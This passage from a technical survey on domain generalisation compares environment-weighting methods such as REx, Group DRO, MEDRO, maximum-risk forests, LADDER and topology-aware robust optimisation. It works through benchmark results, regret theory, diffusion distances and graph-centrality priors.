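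REx helps only if the training environments already differ from each other in the same way that the unseen one differs from them. If colour matched the label 80% of the time in both training environments, the colour model would have equal losses in both, so REx would not penalise it. The environments also need similar amounts of unavoidable error. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 0.05 in hospital A but 0.30 in hospital B, where the labels are noisier. V-REx with $\beta$ above 16 would rank a model with a risk of 0.30 in both hospitals above one that achieves the lowest risk in each. Krueger and colleagues report that REx did poorly in simulations with unequal noise.

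They also prove that equal risks identify the causes of the outcome in a linear system, under strong conditions. The data must include all those causes, and the environments must result from interventions on the inputs, with three different interventions on each. The number of environments needed therefore grows with the number of inputs.

Another method, DRIG, has a guarantee that extends beyond mixtures of the training environments under a linear model. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as minimising the risk on a reference environment plus $\gamma$ times the average excess risk across all environments. With one other environment, equal averaging weights and $\gamma=3$, this is 1.5 times the other environment's risk minus 0.5 times the reference risk, so DRIG also uses a negative weight. If the same linear equations generate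 the data everywhere and the reference environment has the least variation, the objective equals the worst squared error over shifts whose variance is up to $\gamma$ times the average in training.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and ERM

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) treats mixtures of the training environments as interpolation and combinations with bounded negative weights as extrapolation. In a single round, each problem reduces to minimising the largest of $m$ numbers, one per training environment, so extrapolation looks no harder than interpolation. To compare the two, the paper studies a repeated game. In each round, a learner picks a model, an adversary picks a combination of the environments, and the learner incurs the model's risk on that combination. The learner's regret after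 $T$ rounds is its total risk minus that of the best single model in hindsight.

The result for mixtures assumes strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere. If the adversary can always find a mixture on which the learner's model is not optimal, regret grows at least as fast as $\log T$, whatever the learner does. ERM achieves this rate. The lower bound depends on how strongly the environments pull the model in different directions, and only indirectly on their number. Ten environments with almost the same best model may lead to less regret than two with very different ones.

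Extrapolation is harder because subtracting one convex loss from another can produce a nonconvex function. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and its losses on two environments are $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4+\theta^2/2$. Weights of 2 and −1 give $1.5\,\theta^2-\theta^4$, which falls without limit as $\theta$ grows. An adversary that reacts to each model can force regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, so the average regret per round never shrinks to zero.

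Even against a weaker adversary that must fix all its moves in advance, regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy version of ERM achieves that rate if it can solve a non-convex minimisation problem in every round. Keeping regret below linear growth is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. Extrapolation therefore requires far more computation than interpolation, while the gap in achievable regret, $\sqrt{T}$ for extrapolation against $\log T$ for interpolation, is modest by comparison.

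Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM is minimax-optimal for interpolation and that a noisy variant of it is minimax-optimal for extrapolation. Their results concern rates of regret over many rounds, so they do not imply that ERM is the best choice for the next environment. In the one-round game over mixtures, Group DRO has the lowest worst-case risk by definition. Rosenfeld and colleagues prefer the repeated game because a new environment, such as the next hospital, is rarely chosen adversarially. But regret can be low while risk is high if no single model does well everywhere. Their results also assume convexity, which excludes neural networks, and their version of ERM weights every environment seen so far equally, unlike pooled training.

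### The benchmark record

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on DomainBed. Their ERM scored higher than the best published results on four data sets, which they credit to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. On PACS, where the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method.

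Group DRO's average accuracy over the seven data sets was 65.5%, compared with 67.0% for ERM. Three quarters of that deficit comes from DomainNet, where Group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six data sets, their averages differed by 0.4 points. The DomainNet gap was just as large when the settings were chosen on the test environment, so the selection rule does not explain it. The gap may have arisen because a single very hard training environment took most of the weight.

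Koh and colleagues compared the two methods on the ten WILDS data sets. The measure differs between data sets, and all scores are percentages except PovertyMap's, which is a correlation.

| | What is new in the test | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera traps | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
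| GlobalWheat | Wheat fields | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| FMoW | Years | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Reviewers | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | Only the proportions of groups | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Group DRO scored lower on all nine data sets with new environments. The gap is clear on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA, but on Camelyon17, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon it is similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. Group DRO gained 14 points on CivilComments, the only data set whose test environments all occur in training. This fits the theory, since in Camelyon17, for example, the training hospital with the highest loss is not necessarily a good guide to the new one.

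When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training images for GlobalWheat with images from the test regions, ERM's score rose from 49.6 to 63.3, though on a slightly different test set. The difficulty of the new environments therefore does not fully explain ERM's lower score. A better method had plenty of room to improve on it, but putting more weight on the worst training environment did not help.

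### Choosing settings without target data

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty or Group DRO's step size, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them. The first uses held-out examples from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and averages the scores on the omitted ones. The third uses data from the test environment, which would be unavailable in practice. The table gives average accuracy over the seven DomainBed data sets, in per cent. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment, and MMD makes the distribution of features similar across environments.

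| | Held-out training examples | Leave one environment out | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

ERM ranks third of nine methods under the first rule, fourth under the second and sixth under the third. IRM is a point behind ERM under the first rule and slightly ahead under the third. Almost all of that change comes from Colored MNIST, where IRM's accuracy rises from 51.8% to 70.2% and ERM's from 52.0% to 58.5%. Choosing settings by accuracy on held-out training examples favours those that rely most on colour, since colour predicts the label well in training. Even a method that can learn to ignore colour therefore ends up with settings that make it use colour.

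V-REx has the same problem. With settings chosen on held-out training examples, it scored 52.1% on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, against 52.0% for ERM, and 85.8% on PACS, against 85.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 68.7% above because DomainBed averages over three choices of test environment. Still, they provide no evidence that V-REx did better than ERM.

Choosing settings by leaving out whole environments gave lower accuracy than using held-out examples for all nine methods, even though it seems closer to testing on a new environment. Koh and colleagues had better results when they chose settings on a separate set of environments, such as additional camera traps. This did as well as or better than using held-out training examples. They suggest that the number of environments may explain the difference. WILDS data sets tend to have many, whereas DomainBed's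 have few and very different ones. With three training environments in PACS, leaving one out removes a third of them, and a setting that suits cartoons may not suit sketches.

### Recent comparisons and pretrained models

The largest recent comparison supports specialised methods more than its summary suggests. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, starting mostly from pretrained networks and choosing settings on held-out training examples. One method, MOOSA, had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten of their comparisons with several training environments, by 1.0 to 8.3 points, though they describe the gains over ERM as marginal.

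MOOSA gives the network extra tasks during training, such as predicting one type of input from another, so its success is weak evidence about weighting environments. Dong and colleagues did not test Group DRO. Rankings also changed between tasks. A method called MBCD was best on one data set of videos with sound but last at diagnosing motor faults, slightly below ERM. All methods scored far below a model trained on the target. In the motor task, MOOSA reached 78.2% and the target-trained model reached 99.9%.

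Recent image papers often reuse old results for Group DRO. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares methods on PACS using DomainBed's 2020 scores of 85.5% for ERM and 84.4% for Group DRO. Comparing a new method with a 2020 ERM score can make it look better than it is, because ERM has improved since then. *What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports that ERM++, an improved training recipe for ERM, gains 4.2 points over standard ERM on PACS and 3.7 on TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap pictures. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a new method, which adds a step guided by the model's gradients early in training, also improves on the previous best, by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on TerraIncognita.

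Large pretrained models have changed the scores even more. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used pooled ERM to train a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions. Average accuracy on PACS was 95.0% with a small version of CLIP and 98.6% with the largest one tested. Adding information about the environment raised accuracy by 0.1 points with a mid-sized version and made no difference with the largest. With accuracy this high, PACS scores can hardly distinguish weighting methods.

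High scores of this kind may not measure performance on unseen environments at all, because CLIP was trained on pictures from the web, which is full of cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such leakage of test domains into training data often compromises tests of pretrained models, and calls for harder tests on data the models haven't seen.

### One classifier head per environment

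Group DRO uses a single classifier for all environments. Jeong and colleagues proposed MEDRO in 2025, which shares most of the network but adds a separate final classifier, or head, for each training environment. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the risk of head $i$ on environment $j$. The objective is

$$\min_f\;\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{i,i}(f)+\gamma\max_{i,j} R_{i,j}(f)\right]$$

The first term keeps each head's risk low on its own environment, and the second reduces the worst risk among all $m^2$ pairs of heads and environments. For example, suppose head A has a risk of 0.10 on environment A and 0.50 on B, while head B has 0.30 on A and 0.15 on B. The first term is 0.25 and the second is $0.50\gamma$, so training focuses most on lowering head A's risk on B. As in Group DRO, the weights move gradually towards the worst pair. At test time the environment is unknown, so the method averages the heads' outputs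 or uses a small gating network to weight them for each input.

Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set than Group DRO's because it contains more pairs of heads and environments, but every pair still uses data from a training environment. With the usual classification loss, the loss of the averaged output is at most the average loss of the heads. The averaged model's risk on any mixture of the training environments is therefore at most that of the worst pair. There is still no bound outside these mixtures, and the argument for new environments is less direct. Jeong and colleagues show that if all the pairs have roughly equal risks, the shared features have roughly the same relation to the label in every training environment. That relation may then hold in new ones.

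| | ERM | Group DRO | MEDRO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 84.2 | 68.4 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 (%) | 31.0 | 23.9 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap, lower correlation of urban and rural areas | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

MEDRO is well ahead of Group DRO on all three data sets, but only slightly ahead of ERM on iWildCam and PovertyMap, where its lead over ERM is within the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, the size of its lead over ERM depends heavily on which ERM baseline is used. ERM scores 70.8% when training starts from random parameters, 17 points behind MEDRO, and 84.2% when it starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), 3.6 points behind. Jeong and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier work.

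To check whether MEDRO's extra heads alone explain its gain, the researchers trained Group DRO with several heads and averaged their outputs. Over eight data sets with subpopulation shift, the average worst-group accuracy was 67.4% for ordinary Group DRO, 67.8% with several heads and 69.5% for MEDRO. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the mismatched pairs. But reweighting the loss with fixed weights, a much simpler method, scored 68.7% on the same data sets, 0.8 percentage points below MEDRO.

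### Maximum-risk random forests

Most tests of worst-loss weighting use neural networks, which can fit the training data so closely that the weights stop having an effect. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant in each. The recommended version grows ordinary trees, then recomputes each tree's constants to minimise its largest mean squared error in any training environment. Recomputing the constants is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the best ones for each tree.

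Freni and colleagues also address unequal noise. The method can use regret instead of the squared error. Regret here is the error minus the lowest error that any model of the same class could achieve in that environment. In the hospital example above, the model with risks of 0.05 and 0.30 has zero regret in both hospitals, so noisy hospital B no longer dominates.

The guarantee for mixtures also holds for regret, even though regret is not linear in the proportions $q$. The lowest achievable error is a minimum of linear functions of $q$, so it is concave, and subtracting it from the model's error, which is linear in $q$, leaves a convex function. A convex function on a simplex is largest at a corner, and each corner here is a single training environment.

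If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee for regret extends to some environments that are not mixtures of the training environments. Suppose similar patients recover in about two days in one training hospital and four in another, while in a new hospital they all take about three. The new hospital is not a mixture, because a mixture would have some patients near two days and others near four. But the worst training regret still bounds the regret there if, for every kind of patient, the new hospital's average recovery time lies the same fraction of the way between the averages of the two training hospitals. For squared error, this extension also requires equal noise across environments.

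In a simulation, the method was tested on new examples from the three training environments. The method lowered the largest squared error from 24.9 for an ordinary forest to 16.8, close to the theoretical minimum of 16.6, but raised the error on the pooled data from 12.8 to 13.7. To test it on unseen environments, Freni and colleagues used house prices from California's 25 largest counties, training on 20 and testing on the other five. The table gives the largest squared error in any of the five test counties for each of five such splits.

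| Split | Ordinary forest | Maximum-risk forest | Group DRO, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The maximum-risk forest had a lower worst error than the ordinary forest in four of the five splits. Three of the improvements were statistically significant, but only the one in split III was large, at 23%. In split II, the maximum-risk forest's error was 24% higher. Freni and colleagues suggest that the counties in split II are easy to predict, so concentrating on hard counties helps little there. The comparison between the two forests is more informative than the one with Group DRO, where the type of model also differs.

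They also drew 200 random sets of five test counties, and the maximum-risk forest had the lower worst error in 126 of them. They report a p-value of 0.0001, but the sets share counties and so are not independent, which makes the evidence weaker than the p-value implies.

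## Distances and graphs between environments

A high loss on a training environment doesn't show how similar that environment is to the unseen one. To use similarity, a method needs distances between environments, or a graph whose edges join environments assumed to be close. The edges can come from outside knowledge, such as a map, or from the data.

### Known neighbours

In *Graph-Relational Domain Adaptation*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) start from a given graph. In their weather task, the environments are the 48 contiguous US states, and an edge joins two states that share a border. Their method also trains on unlabelled data from the target states. An encoder network turns each input into a vector, and a second network takes the vectors of two examples and predicts whether their environments are neighbours. They train the encoder to make this prediction fail, while a third network predicts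 the label from the same vectors.

The graph determines what the encoder must hide. If all environments are neighbours, the vectors must have the same distribution in each, as older methods require. In a chain of three, the middle environment's distribution must be the average of the other two. If 20% of one end's vectors and 60% of the other's fall in some region, 40% of the middle environment's vectors must fall there. In a star, the centre's distribution must be the average of all the outer environments' distributions. Training imposes these relations, so they are not evidence that central environments naturally resemble mixtures of the others.

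The gains are large when the graph carries the right information. On DG-15, a synthetic data set with 15 environments and two classes, the method reached 84.4% accuracy, against 72.4% for the best method that ignores the graph. Xu and colleagues gave each environment in DG-15 a random direction in the plane, which determines where its two classes lie and how likely it is to share an edge with each other environment. Two environments whose directions differ by an angle $\theta$ are neighbours with probability $(1+\cos\theta)/2$, which is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 at a right angle and 0 for opposite ones. By construction, neighbours tend to have similar decision boundaries.

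Real graphs come with no such guarantee. On photographs of cars, where each combination of viewpoint and year of manufacture is an environment, the method scored 51.0% and the best method without the graph scored 50.2%. Two environments were neighbours if their viewpoints or their years were the same or close. A front view from 2009 and a rear view from 2014, for example, are both neighbours of the front view from 2014. Any two environments are therefore at most two steps apart, so path length is a poor measure of how different they are.

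The number of borders between states is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Xu and colleagues trained a network on the 24 eastern states without adaptation and tested it on the western ones. Its mean squared error was 1.85 in states one border away from the training states, 1.99 two borders away and 1.94 farther away. When they trained on northern states and tested on southern ones, the corresponding errors were 2.26, 1.90 and 3.03.

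### From data to distances

Where nobody can supply a graph, Qiao and Peng compute one from the training data. They train a model by ERM and take the features $\phi(x)$ that it extracts from each example. They then measure the affinity of every pair of examples, whichever environments the two come from:

$$A_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_j)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The affinity is 1 for identical features and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Two normalisations turn the affinities into a random walk over the examples:

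$$M_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{a_i a_j},\quad a_i=\sum_j A_{ij},\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}}$$

Dividing by $a_i a_j$ stops the walk from favouring a region just because it holds many examples. The second division makes each row sum to one, so $S_{ij}$ is the probability of stepping from example $i$ to example $j$. The matrix $S$ is the diffusion operator, and $S^t$ gives the probabilities after $t$ steps.

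Each environment $e$ then gets a density estimate at several time scales:

$$\mu_e^{(t)}=\frac{1}{n_e}S^t\mathbf{1}_e$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_e$ has a one for each example from $e$ and zeros elsewhere. Entry $i$ of $\mu_e^{(t)}$ is the probability that a walk from example $i$ is at one of $e$'s examples after $t$ steps, divided by $n_e$. Short walks show fine detail but make all environments that do not overlap look equally far apart. Longer walks blur the estimates, and nearby environments begin to overlap before distant ones.

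The diffusion earth mover's distance, from Tong, Huguet and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Earth Mover's Distance and Distribution Embeddings*, combines the scales $t=1,2,4,\dots,2^K$:

$$D(e,e')=\left\|\mu_e^{(2^K)}-\mu_{e'}^{(2^K)}\right\|_1+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}2^{-(K-k-1)\alpha}\left\|\Delta_e^{k}-\Delta_{e'}^{k}\right\|_1,\qquad \Delta_e^{k}=\mu_e^{(2^{k+1})}-\mu_e^{(2^k)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums absolute differences. The constant $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 0.5 and usually close to 0.5, gives more weight to differences at coarse scales.

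As an invented example, take three environments with one example each, whose features are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and set $\sigma=1$ and $K=1$. The density estimates at the three examples are:

| | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A (feature 0) | 0.76, 0.24, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.31, 0.07 |
| B (feature 1) | 0.22, 0.52, 0.22 | 0.29, 0.38, 0.29 |
| C (feature 2) | 0.01, 0.24, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.31, 0.63 |

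For A and B, the two-step estimates differ by 0.63 in total and the changes between the steps differ by 0.41, so their distance is 1.04. The distance between A and C is 1.50. The ordinary earth mover's distance (the Wasserstein distance described earlier) would be 1 for A and B and 2 for A and C. The first two distances are therefore in the right order, but their ratio is about 1.4 instead of 2.

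Tong and colleagues prove that, with enough data from a smooth closed surface, their distance is within a constant factor of an earth mover's distance measured along that surface. The two distances can therefore order pairs of environments differently when the pairs are about equally far apart, which matters if the ranking decides which pairs get an edge. In a test on 70,000 images of digits spread over a sphere, the method found 61% of each image's ten true nearest neighbours. Two tree-based approximations found 39% and 29%.

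The advantage of the diffusion version is speed. Finding nearest neighbours among $m$ distributions over $n$ points takes on the order of $m^2n^3$ operations with the exact distance, but roughly $mn$ with the diffusion version if most entries of $S$ are zero and its high powers are simple enough to compress. Otherwise, the number of operations can still grow with $n^3$. Tong and colleagues needed the speed to compare 210 blood samples containing 22 million cells, which they first reduced to a graph of 27,000 nodes. With six training environments of 100 examples each, as in Qiao and Peng's use of DG-15, there are only 15 pairs to compare, so computing the exact distance would be practical.

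### From distances to edges

Qiao and Peng rank environments by betweenness centrality, which counts shortest paths, so they need edges as well as distances. Their paper does not explain how they turn distances into edges, but the rule is in the code they released as *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization (TRO)* (Qiao and Peng, 2023). The code joins two environments if their distance is below a chosen percentile of all entries in the distance matrix. Every edge then counts as one step, regardless of the distance between the environments.

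Without such a cut-off, every pair of environments would have an edge and no environment would lie strictly between two others, so there would be no centrality to measure. This is because the diffusion distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third environment is never shorter than the direct route. In the example above, the distance from A to C is 1.50 directly and 2.08 through B. B becomes central only if the cut-off falls between 1.04 and 1.50, because that removes the edge from A to C.

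The code sets the cut-off at the 80th percentile for DG-15 and the 40th for DG-60, a larger synthetic set with 60 environments, and gives no reason for the difference. Both datasets use six environments for training. The distance matrix has 36 entries, with each of the 15 pairs listed twice and six zeros on the diagonal. Barring ties, the 80th percentile keeps 11 of the 15 edges and the 40th keeps 4. Connecting six environments takes at least five edges, so some pairs in the DG-60 graph have no path between them.

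In the centrality scores stored in the code for DG-15, one environment has a score of 0.4 and the other five have zero. If these scores come from the 80th-percentile cut-off, the only graph that fits them has five environments all joined to each other and a sixth, the outlier, joined to just one of the five. That one environment gets its entire score from being the outlier's only neighbour. A slightly higher cut-off would have given the outlier a second neighbour, and the two neighbours would have shared the score equally.

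With three training environments and a cutoff at the 80th percentile, the graph is always a chain if the three pairwise distances differ, because the two closer pairs get an edge and the farthest pair does not. Qiao and Peng report such a chain for PACS with cartoons held out. Art is in the middle, and they suggest this is because it combines photographs with various styles. If they used the 80th percentile there too, the rule guaranteed a chain, and the data determined only which environment was in the middle.

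The code also differs from the paper in how it measures distance. The paper's formula adds up absolute differences, but the code calls a standard distance function without naming a metric, so it uses the default, Euclidean distance. Both metrics put the pairs in the same order in the three-point example, but the order can differ in other cases. The released code covers only the two synthetic data sets, so the rule used for the weather, flood and image graphs remains unknown.

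### What the distance measures

The distance compares features and never uses the labels directly, so two environments with the same inputs and opposite labels are at distance zero. Colored MNIST comes close to this case. Red and green are about equally common in every environment, so a network whose features recorded only colour would place the test environment at almost zero distance from the training ones, even though colour usually indicates the wrong label there. Features that also recorded shape would reveal a difference, because colour agrees with the class that the shape suggests for 65% and 70% of the digits in the two training environments, but for only 30% in the test environment.

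Qiao and Peng chose ERM features because, they argue, a model trained by ERM picks up spurious correlations, which preserve the identity of each environment. A model trained to ignore such cues would make the environments look alike, leaving little difference to measure. The argument is sound for telling environments apart. But ERM keeps cues that helped prediction on the pooled training data, and environments with more examples have more influence on which cues those are. The features may therefore miss a difference that did not help prediction in training, such as a new camera's tint, even if it causes errors later.

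The opposite problem can arise when the network fits its training data very closely, because its last features may then contain little information beyond the predicted class. The distance would then mostly reflect differences in how common each class is. Two hospitals with the same proportion of sick patients would look close, even if their scanners produced very different images.

DG-15 cannot expose these problems because the same direction determines both the inputs and the decision boundary, so environments with similar inputs need similar classifiers.

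### Graphs over single examples

The affinities above also define a graph, but its nodes are examples rather than environments. Some robust methods use this kind of graph directly. In *Topology-Aware Dynamic Reweighting for Distribution Shifts on Graph*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) classify the nodes of a network. They reweight the examples during training by letting weight flow along the edges, without needing environment labels. Geometric Wasserstein DRO applies a similar idea to data that don't come as a network, using a graph that joins each example to its nearest neighbours.

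In both methods, the graph limits how weight can spread among examples, which makes it harder for all the weight to concentrate on a few isolated outliers. Neither method ranks environments by their position, so the good results that Zheng and colleagues report on node classification are not evidence for weighting central environments, despite the methods' similar names.

### Distance to a known target

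When unlabelled data from the target are available, a method can measure the distance to the target itself and do without a graph. Jiang and colleagues do this in LADDER, which weights each training environment's classifier by style distance to the target. They train one encoder to capture the content that predicts the label and another to capture style, meaning whatever identifies the environment. The classifiers use only the content. The style vectors of an environment's examples form its fingerprint, and an approximate Wasserstein distance $d_e$ measures how far each fingerprint is from the target's. Among the nearest few environments, the weights are

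$$w_e=\frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

With distances of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 and $\tau=0.5$, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\tau=5$ they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, close to equal.

Jiang and colleagues' smoothness condition states openly what Qiao and Peng's distance leaves implicit. If $\eta_e$ is the rule linking content to labels in environment $e$ and $\nu_e$ its style distribution, the condition is

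$$d(\eta_e,\eta_{e'})\le L\,W_1(\nu_e,\nu_{e'})$$

for some constant $L$, where $d$ measures the difference between two rules and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance. Two environments may still differ in style and share a rule. Engineers can check the condition among the training environments, where they have labels. On satellite images grouped by year, Jiang and colleagues found that the classifier from one year tended to have a higher loss on another year the further apart the two were in style. The check covers one training run and 11 training years, and it cannot include the target.

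Under this condition, they bound the expected error of the averaged classifier for linear models on the content features. One part of the bound comes from fitting each classifier and depends mostly on the smallest environment. A second comes from estimating the fingerprints from limited samples, and it shrinks slowly if style has many dimensions. A third depends on coverage, meaning how close the nearest training environments are to the target. If style varies along three dimensions, halving this part takes eight times as many environments. Errors in the encoders add a final part, which adding environments does not remove.

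Jiang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the condition holds. They placed nine training environments at equal intervals from −5 to 5 on a line, and both the classification rule and the variance of two style features changed steadily along the line. On a target at position 2, LADDER reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for ERM and 80.8% for a classifier trained on the target. LADDER did about as well as equal weights with a single unlabelled target example, but ten were enough for an improvement at a suitable $\tau$.

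The tests on real images distinguish the effect of the weights from the effect of training separate classifiers. They use two data sets from WILDS, FMoW with new years as the test environments and iWildCam with new camera traps. ARM-CML, a competing method, gives the network a learned average of the unlabelled target images as an extra input. All scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

| | FMoW, accuracy | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
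|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 29.5 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
| LADDER, nearest environment only | 49.1 | 30.7 | 58.0 | 11.6 |
| LADDER, weights from an environment classifier | 50.0 | 30.7 | 59.2 | 12.0 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On FMoW, LADDER gained 3.5 points of accuracy over ERM. Equal weights gained 3.0, so most of the benefit came from the separate classifiers and their encoders, and the style distances added about half a point. On iWildCam, using the distances raised accuracy by 17 points over equal weights. Camera traps differ greatly in their surroundings and animals, so averaging the classifiers of all 64 training locations equally works badly.

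A simpler weighting method did almost as well on iWildCam. It uses a classifier to predict which training environment each image resembles, then averages the predictions over each camera location. LADDER was 2.5 points more accurate, but results varied by two to three points between runs. LADDER's macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones, was no better than ERM's, within the variation between runs. The baselines were also weak. Koh and colleagues' ERM had almost three times the macro F1 on iWildCam, though under a different protocol, and slightly outperformed LADDER in FMoW's worst region.

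## Centrality as a prior on the weights

When no target data are available, a graph of environments can still provide weights if central environments count for more. Qiao and Peng's topology-aware robust optimisation (TRO) sets each training environment's prior weight from its centrality. The weights can then change in response to the losses, subject to a penalty that grows as they move further from the prior.

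### Degree, closeness and betweenness

Measures of centrality come largely from the study of social networks. A node's degree centrality is its number of edges. Its closeness centrality is one divided by its average distance, in steps, from the other nodes. For betweenness centrality, one takes each pair of other nodes, finds the fraction of shortest paths between them that run through the node, and adds up these fractions. In a chain of five environments, 1-2-3-4-5, the scores are:

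| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closeness | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Environment 3 has a betweenness of 4 because it lies between 1 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 2 and 5.

The measures can rank hospitals differently. Suppose two groups of three hospitals are each fully connected, and a seventh hospital is joined to one member of each group. The seventh ties for the fewest edges, with two, but it has the highest betweenness because all nine shortest paths between the groups run through it.

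Qiao and Peng use betweenness, citing Linton Freeman's 1977 work on networks, according to which nodes with high betweenness have more control because more information passes through them. Nothing passes along the edges between floods or hospitals, so using betweenness in training needs a separate argument.

### Two formulas for the prior

Qiao and Peng define betweenness in two ways, depending on where the graph comes from. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of training environments and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of test environments. Let $g_{st}$ be the number of shortest paths between environments $s$ and $t$, of which $g_{st}(e)$ run through $e$. If the graph is known in advance, such as a map of neighbouring states, the score is

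$$c_e^{\text{physical}}=\sum_{s\in\mathcal{T}}\;\sum_{t\in\mathcal{U}}\frac{g_{st}(e)}{g_{st}}.$$

If the graph is computed from the training data, the test environments are not in it, and both ends of each path are training environments:

$$c_e^{\text{data}}=\sum_{s,t\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{g_{st}(e)}{g_{st}}.$$

A softmax then turns the scores into a prior, which is positive and sums to one:

$$p_e=\frac{\exp(c_e)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}}\exp(c_j)}$$

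The physical formula uses the test environments' positions in the graph but no data from them, so an engineer has to know which states the model will serve before computing the weights.

Suppose the training environments are 1, 2 and 3 in the chain, and the test environments are 4 and 5. Counting each pair once and leaving out the ends of each path gives:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
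| Data-driven prior | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Physical score | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical prior | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

Among the training environments, only the path from 1 to 3 passes through an intermediate environment, which is 2, so only 2 has a positive data-driven score. Every path from 1 or 2 to the test environments passes through 3, which gets most of the weight in the physical prior.

The data-driven prior therefore favours the middle of the training set, while the physical prior favours the environment next to the unseen ones. If the two test environments were at the other end of the chain, beyond 1, the physical prior would be reversed, with 0.87 on environment 1. With one test environment at each end, it would give each training environment a third. The data-driven prior is the same in all three cases because the graph of the training environments does not change.

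When every training environment is joined to every other, all the data-driven scores are zero and the prior is uniform. Qiao and Peng acknowledge this case and say that TRO then balances the average loss against the worst loss. *Graph-Relational Distributionally Robust Optimization*, their earlier workshop paper, also covered graphs that are only partly known.

### The scale of the scores

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the way paths are counted affects the prior only if it changes those differences. Including the ends of each path doesn't change them if the graph is connected, because each of the three training environments is an end of two pairs and every score rises by two. Counting each pair in both directions doubles the differences. The data-driven sum, read literally, counts pairs this way, which raises the score of environment 2 from 1 to 2 and its prior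 weight from 0.58 to 0.79.

Scores also grow with the number of environments. In the weather task, with 24 training states and 24 test states, the physical formula sums over 576 pairs. Under a softmax, a state that lies on the only shortest path for ten more pairs than another state gets about 22,000 times as much prior weight. Without rescaling, the softmax can put nearly all the weight on one state.

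Network software often divides betweenness by the number of pairs, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Qiao and Peng's formulas omit this division, although it can change the prior a great deal. Suppose one of six training environments lies on the only shortest path for four of the ten pairs of other environments, and the other five have scores of zero. Its unscaled score is 4, which gives it a prior weight of 0.92. Dividing by the number of pairs lowers its score to 0.4 and its prior weight to 0.23. Each of the others then gets 0.15, so the prior is not far from uniform, which would give each environment 0.17.

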